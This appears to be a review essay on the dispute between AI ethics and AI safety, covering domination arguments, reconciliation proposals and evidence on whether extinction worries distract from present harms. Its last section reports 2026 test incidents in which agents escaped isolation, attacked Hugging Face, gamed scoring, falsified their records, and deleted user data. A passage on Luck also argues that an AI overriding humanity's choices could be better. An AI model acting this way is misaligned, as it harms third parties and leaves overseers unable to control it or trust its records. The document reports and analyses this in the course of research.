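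Companies may benefit too. Bareis and colleagues argue that a firm is sure to get attention if it warns that AI might escape human control while building that AI. The warning also advertises the product's power. Some of these firms also own the social media platforms and chatbots through which people learn about AI. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, sees a longer tradition of bold predictions in AI, encouraged by vague theory and the start-up habit of "fake it 'till you make it".

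The record is more mixed than this suggests. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The Center for AI Safety helped draft a Californian bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests and made large AI companies liable for some harms. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Bareis and colleagues treat both as examples of the influence of existential-risk thinking, but neither would clearly have benefited the industry.

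They also name the investor Marc Andreessen, whom they describe as a tech accelerationist, among the people who helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy. Accelerationists want AI built faster, so it is odd to group them with people who asked for a pause. The objection would be stronger if it were about particular rules, such as a licence so expensive that only the largest companies could afford one.

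### A kind master is still a master

Sparrow also points out that the Thiel Foundation partly funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and that Musk gave money to the Future of Life Institute. Sparrow suggests that people with such backers have little incentive to ask whether great power is compatible with other people's freedom, even if its owner uses it kindly. This claim about their motives is only a suspicion, but the question is a good one regardless.

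The article, a peer-reviewed Open Forum piece, discusses what its opponents call the "Friendly AI problem", which is how to ensure that a superintelligence would care about human welfare. It starts from Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow thinks that being a pet is bad even for the lucky ones, whereas most people who worry about superintelligence try to improve our odds of being lucky.

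The argument uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's version of the republican theory of freedom. On this theory, one party dominates another if it holds arbitrary power over some of the other's choices, whether or not it ever uses that power. A more familiar view counts people as free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want.

Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people it affects, as those people see them. A master who never gives an order still has this power, so even a slave whom the master leaves alone is unfree. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that could do as it liked with humanity would dominate humanity even if it never used that power.

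Sparrow considers several ways around this problem. The AI might interfere only for people's own good, but a benevolent dictator might do the same. It might ask people what they want and carry out their wishes, as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow thinks this idea has some merit, but citizens can remain free under a powerful government only because they can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that nobody could do that to a superintelligence, which is why its friendliness seemed so important to begin with.

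A third possibility is to guarantee that the AI will never want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this pushes republican intuitions to their limits. Still, people remain at the mercy of an AI that could harm them if it ever wanted to. They would be safe from domination only if it were unable to act against their interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, or that a machine with that limit would be a genuine agent. Fixing the AI's motives permanently would also be dangerous if its idea of human interests were slightly wrong.

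Pettit's "eyeball test" adds a more everyday check, which is whether citizens are free enough to look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. People living beside a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to please it, as dogs try to please their owners, and would find it hard to plan while wondering how it might react.

Sparrow takes the future danger seriously for the sake of argument but declines to say how likely superintelligence is. Sparrow concludes that if AI research really might produce a superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do that research at all. Sparrow calls work on friendly AI "a distraction" from the option of not building a superintelligence, rather than from present harms. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which humanity should agree to become AI's pet, provided everyone recognises what it would be giving up.

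### Could domination be worth it?

Luck (2024) replied in the same journal with *Freedom, AI and God*. The article is labelled "Main Paper" but ends with an editor's note about the Curmudgeon Corner, so its category is unclear, though it is a proper philosophical argument either way.

Luck applies Sparrow's reasoning to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could vote God out. If people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist because it would dominate them, they should not want God to exist either. Many people would find that conclusion hard to accept, including some nonbelievers who would like God to exist.

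Luck then imagines two futures in which AI has made humanity rich, decadent and afraid of strangers. In both, people decide to attack any alien civilisation that might become a rival. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can override those interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, although the AI dominates humanity. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as possible, but not so much that nobody could override them for the right reasons. Luck compares this power to override with the power parents have over their children, which the children cannot control.

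This shows that freedom from domination can be worth giving up in an extreme case. It doesn't show that nothing is lost by giving it up. The example also makes the choice easier by stipulating that the AI is right. In practice, people would have to decide whether to trust a system before they knew how it would use its power, and they could not take the power back if they were wrong. Luck is not particularly confident that a real superintelligence would be the right kind of master.

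Sparrow's objection also divides longtermists. Those who measure the future only by how happy people are could consider a billion years of life as contented pets a great success, while those who think freedom is a large part of humanity's potential could consider it an existential catastrophe. For the second group, the size of the future would be a reason to agree with Sparrow.

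## Attempts at reconciliation and the evidence on distraction

People who never agree about the value of distant generations may still agree on what to do this year. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, published in AI & Society, Baum (2018) deliberately took neither side and looked for work that both could support.

### Presentists, futurists and a new dividing line

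Baum calls people who prioritize existing and near-term AI "presentists", and those who prioritize radically transformative future AI "futurists". Some experts are both. Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, is a typical presentist. She wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016 that hand-wringing about superintelligence was a distraction from the racism and sexism already built into algorithms. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about future AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

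Motives vary within each faction. Some futurists want to build a general intelligence, a long-standing goal of their field. Others reason that if all lives count equally, the many future lives must count too. Baum finds it ironic that the same principle of equality leads one person to fight racial bias in criminal sentencing and another to neglect it for the sake of the far future. Many presentist researchers avoid long-term AI because nobody can test claims about it and they fear losing respectability. Others want to repair harms they can already see.

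Baum therefore proposes dividing the field into "intellectualists", who want to develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who want to develop it for its effects on society. Crawford and a futurist who fears extinction would both be societalists, allied against colleagues who think the consequences are someone else's responsibility. Baum sides with the societalists and suggests three ways for them to serve near-term and long-term aims together.

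Baum's first proposal is to make it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work. He would start with discrimination, military uses and the safety of self-driving cars, because it is easier to persuade people to care about these subjects. Norms can last, as norms against slavery have, so researchers who learn to care about the effects of today's systems should still care when more powerful ones arrive. Thinking about ethics may also lead some of them to worry about future generations, as it did many futurists.

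The second is technical research that applies to any AI. Baum's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues about preventing unintended harm. It discusses near-term systems, but Amodei thought the same problems would matter for later ones. People in both factions praised the paper.

The third is policy. Lawyers who study liability for driverless cars learn how AI works, which prepares them for harder cases. Governments could hire more people with technical training, following the example of existing science fellowships in the United States. Legislators could also write rules in general terms, such as "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society", so that the rules still apply when the technology changes.

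### Who decides what benefits society?

This is a good answer to the objection about attention when one project serves both aims, because people can start it without first agreeing on priorities. But some projects serve only one aim, and money spent on repairing a welfare agency's software cannot also pay for research on how a superintelligence might deceive its makers. Baum leaves such choices to "normal ethical and political debate".

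The critics who object to the power of donors and companies think that this debate is unequal, and Baum says little about who can take part in it. A rule requiring the "more beneficial" design gives much power to whoever interprets it. Technical experts in government might help officials stand up to companies, or they might bring the companies' assumptions with them. Amodei now runs Anthropic, one of the most powerful AI companies, and someone can accept that he wants to benefit society and still object to how much he gets to decide. The proposal comes closest to answering this objection where it mentions new institutions for governing AI, but it does not describe them.

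*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) warns against limiting "safety" to catastrophic harm from future systems, because this would exclude experts on present harms from political discussions about safety and could let companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. A broader definition would also fit the work researchers already do. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mainly peer-reviewed research, found a great deal of safety work on practical problems with current systems.

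The AI safety and AI ethics factions remain separate. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83% of co-authorship links were between researchers in the same category, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

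The divide is real but less complete than these figures suggest. Roytburg and Miller classified people by the keywords in their papers, and 51% of those with at least two papers had used both safety and ethics terms. Also, people in most fields write mainly with close colleagues.

### Technicians and philosophers

Futurists also disagree about power. In *AI & Society*, Ross Graham compared two groups of academic writers on the ethics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine at least as competent as humans. Graham searched Engineering Village, a database of technical research, and PhilPapers, a philosophy archive, for work that mentioned ethics together with AGI, superintelligence or a similar term. The search found 81 articles and books, of which 38 came from Engineering Village, 39 from PhilPapers and four from both.

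Graham called the first group "technicians" and the second "philosophy-adjacent disciplines". Graham used inductive discourse analysis, in which a researcher labels passages by what they argue and gradually groups the labels into themes, instead of starting with a fixed list. A theme counted as present in a text if at least one paragraph argued for it.

Both groups treated existential risk as the central ethical problem of AGI and accepted a strong moral obligation to future generations. They were unsure whether morality requires consciousness and wondered what would count as human if people merged with machines. Both criticised utilitarianism, and Graham was surprised that the technicians were more sympathetic to moral rules. One can therefore take duties to future people seriously without multiplying 10¹⁶ lives by a small probability.

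Technicians and the philosophical group disagreed about who should govern AGI. The technicians tended to want more authority for technical experts, because they thought the public lacked the knowledge to judge and elected politicians were short-sighted. The philosophical group preferred slower, more democratic decisions. Some doubted that anyone could be an expert on a machine that nobody had built, and some feared that a perfectly controllable AGI might serve only a small group.

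The technicians also preferred giving modest grants to many teams over funding a single crash programme like the Manhattan Project. Funding many teams might spread power more widely, but in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely.

Graham's labels are rough because they depend on the database rather than the writer's profession. Graham quotes Stuart Armstrong and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on both sides. The agreement about existential risk is also less impressive than it sounds, since scholars who consider AGI a fantasy seldom write about its ethics. The study is better evidence that people who fear existential risk can still disagree about democracy.

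### Does fear of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes two possibilities. If the attention available for AI's social effects is fixed, more attention to existential risk means less for present harms. But warnings about extinction may also get new people interested in AI, and some of them may then start to care about discrimination or surveillance. Evidence is needed to determine which effect is larger.

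The most direct test comes from three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi ran in 2024. There were 10,800 participants, each of whom took part in only one experiment. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi showed each participant five headlines with short introductory texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

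The table gives the average effect of reading the existential-risk headlines. "Unclear" marks results that were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, unclear |
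| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36, unclear | +0.07, unclear |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, unclear |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. In Study 3, all groups still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Only the 0.42-point drop in Study 2 fits the distraction claim, and it just missed the usual threshold for significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3.

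But the participants could give every danger a high score, while a parliament with limited time or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. Participants also read only five headlines, while the distraction claim is usually about months or years of coverage. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes made a more cautious claim than the one in the article's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

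Another survey makes it even less likely that extinction dominates public concern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a survey that tested different messages about AI on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and warnings about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

None of this shows what donors and officials do. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority after conversations with a fairly small circle of people, so a cause can attract a lot of money without much public interest.

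### Attention and money since 2023

In spring 2023, prominent researchers and executives signed open letters about the dangers of AI, and critics complained that these warnings were drawing attention away from present harms. The best-known attempt to test this complaint against evidence is a post that year by Grunewald on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's own discussion site. Häggström reads Grunewald's evidence as pointing to a substantial net increase in attention and resources for AI ethics during the rest of the year.

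Grants to three organisations concerned with present harms illustrate this. The yearly averages allow for the different lengths of the grants.

| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant | 2023 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over 5 years ($0.11 million a year) | $1.33 million over 3 years ($0.44 million a year) |
| Ford Foundation to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $1.00 million over 3 years ($0.33 million a year) | $1.10 million over 2 years ($0.55 million a year) |
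| MacArthur Foundation to AI for the People | $0.20 million over 2 years ($0.10 million a year) | $0.35 million over 2 years ($0.18 million a year) |

In November 2023, ten American philanthropies also promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the month before, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The evidence from Google searches was weaker and more mixed. In a simple statistical model, interest in existential risk had no clear effect on interest in most of the people and topics examined, but it was associated with more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and less in copyright.

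At Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, however, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international and national bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation.

This evidence is now dated, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Even for 2023, the evidence is limited. ChatGPT had made every AI topic more popular, so the Algorithmic Justice League might have grown even faster without the warnings about extinction. Foundations can also take months to approve a grant, so the 2023 awards may reflect earlier priorities. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls the distraction claim largely unsupported, but it relies partly on Grunewald and so adds little independent evidence.

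Newer figures on academic research support the critics better. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. About 35 of the papers accepted in 2020, or 0.5%, were on safety. By 2025 this had risen to about 1,290, or 6.4%, more than were on ethics. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

Safety research could have grown rapidly without reducing the amount of ethics research, because the total number of papers nearly tripled in those years and a field could publish more even as its share fell. Silva's category of safety also includes research on how models work and how to secure them, much of which has little to do with extinction.

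AI companies' frameworks for when to stop or restrict a dangerous model are more worrying. According to Silva, most contain triggers for loss of control, cyberattacks and help with weapons, but none for racial discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. A company can therefore comply with its own safety policy while its model treats Black job applicants unfairly. The priority given to catastrophe has visibly shaped these rules, though without it the companies might have written none.

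None of these studies documents a case in which a foundation cut a programme on discrimination to pay for work on extinction, or a government dropped a bill for the same reason. Such a case would be better evidence of distraction.

### Is loss of control still speculative?

Critics often contrast real present harms with speculative future ones. Loss of control over AI used to belong clearly in the second group, but in 2026 AI agents broke into real companies' computer systems during security tests. Häggström had argued in 2024 that even "long-term" had become misleading, since many experts expected the decisive advances within a decade.

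In July, OpenAI was testing agents it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and sometimes succeeded on a small scale. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

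In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to it. One model downloaded a company's user data and deleted records. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had explained away evidence to the contrary and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models did not work together or hide what they had done.

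*The six capacities of responsible autonomy* treats human failure as the default explanation for harmful AI behaviour, and warns against blaming a trait of the machine for the results of bad engineering and oversight. That explanation is partly right for Anthropic's incidents, which the company thinks would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. But poor isolation only gave the models the opportunity, and the behaviour also depends on the model. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations, the model from the most serious incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

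None of these incidents came close to causing extinction. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of an attempt to pass a test. The incidents support Dung's claim that AI can pursue goals its designers did not intend, but not the further claim that it will try to disempower humanity. Hacking incidents also cannot show how much weight people should give to lives a million years from now.

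A presentist can want better control of AI agents without settling either question. Baum predicted that some of what was then long-term AI would become near-term AI, and that people who cared about its effects on society would turn their attention to it. The companies whose systems the agents entered are present victims, like the families who lose their benefits because of a faulty program.
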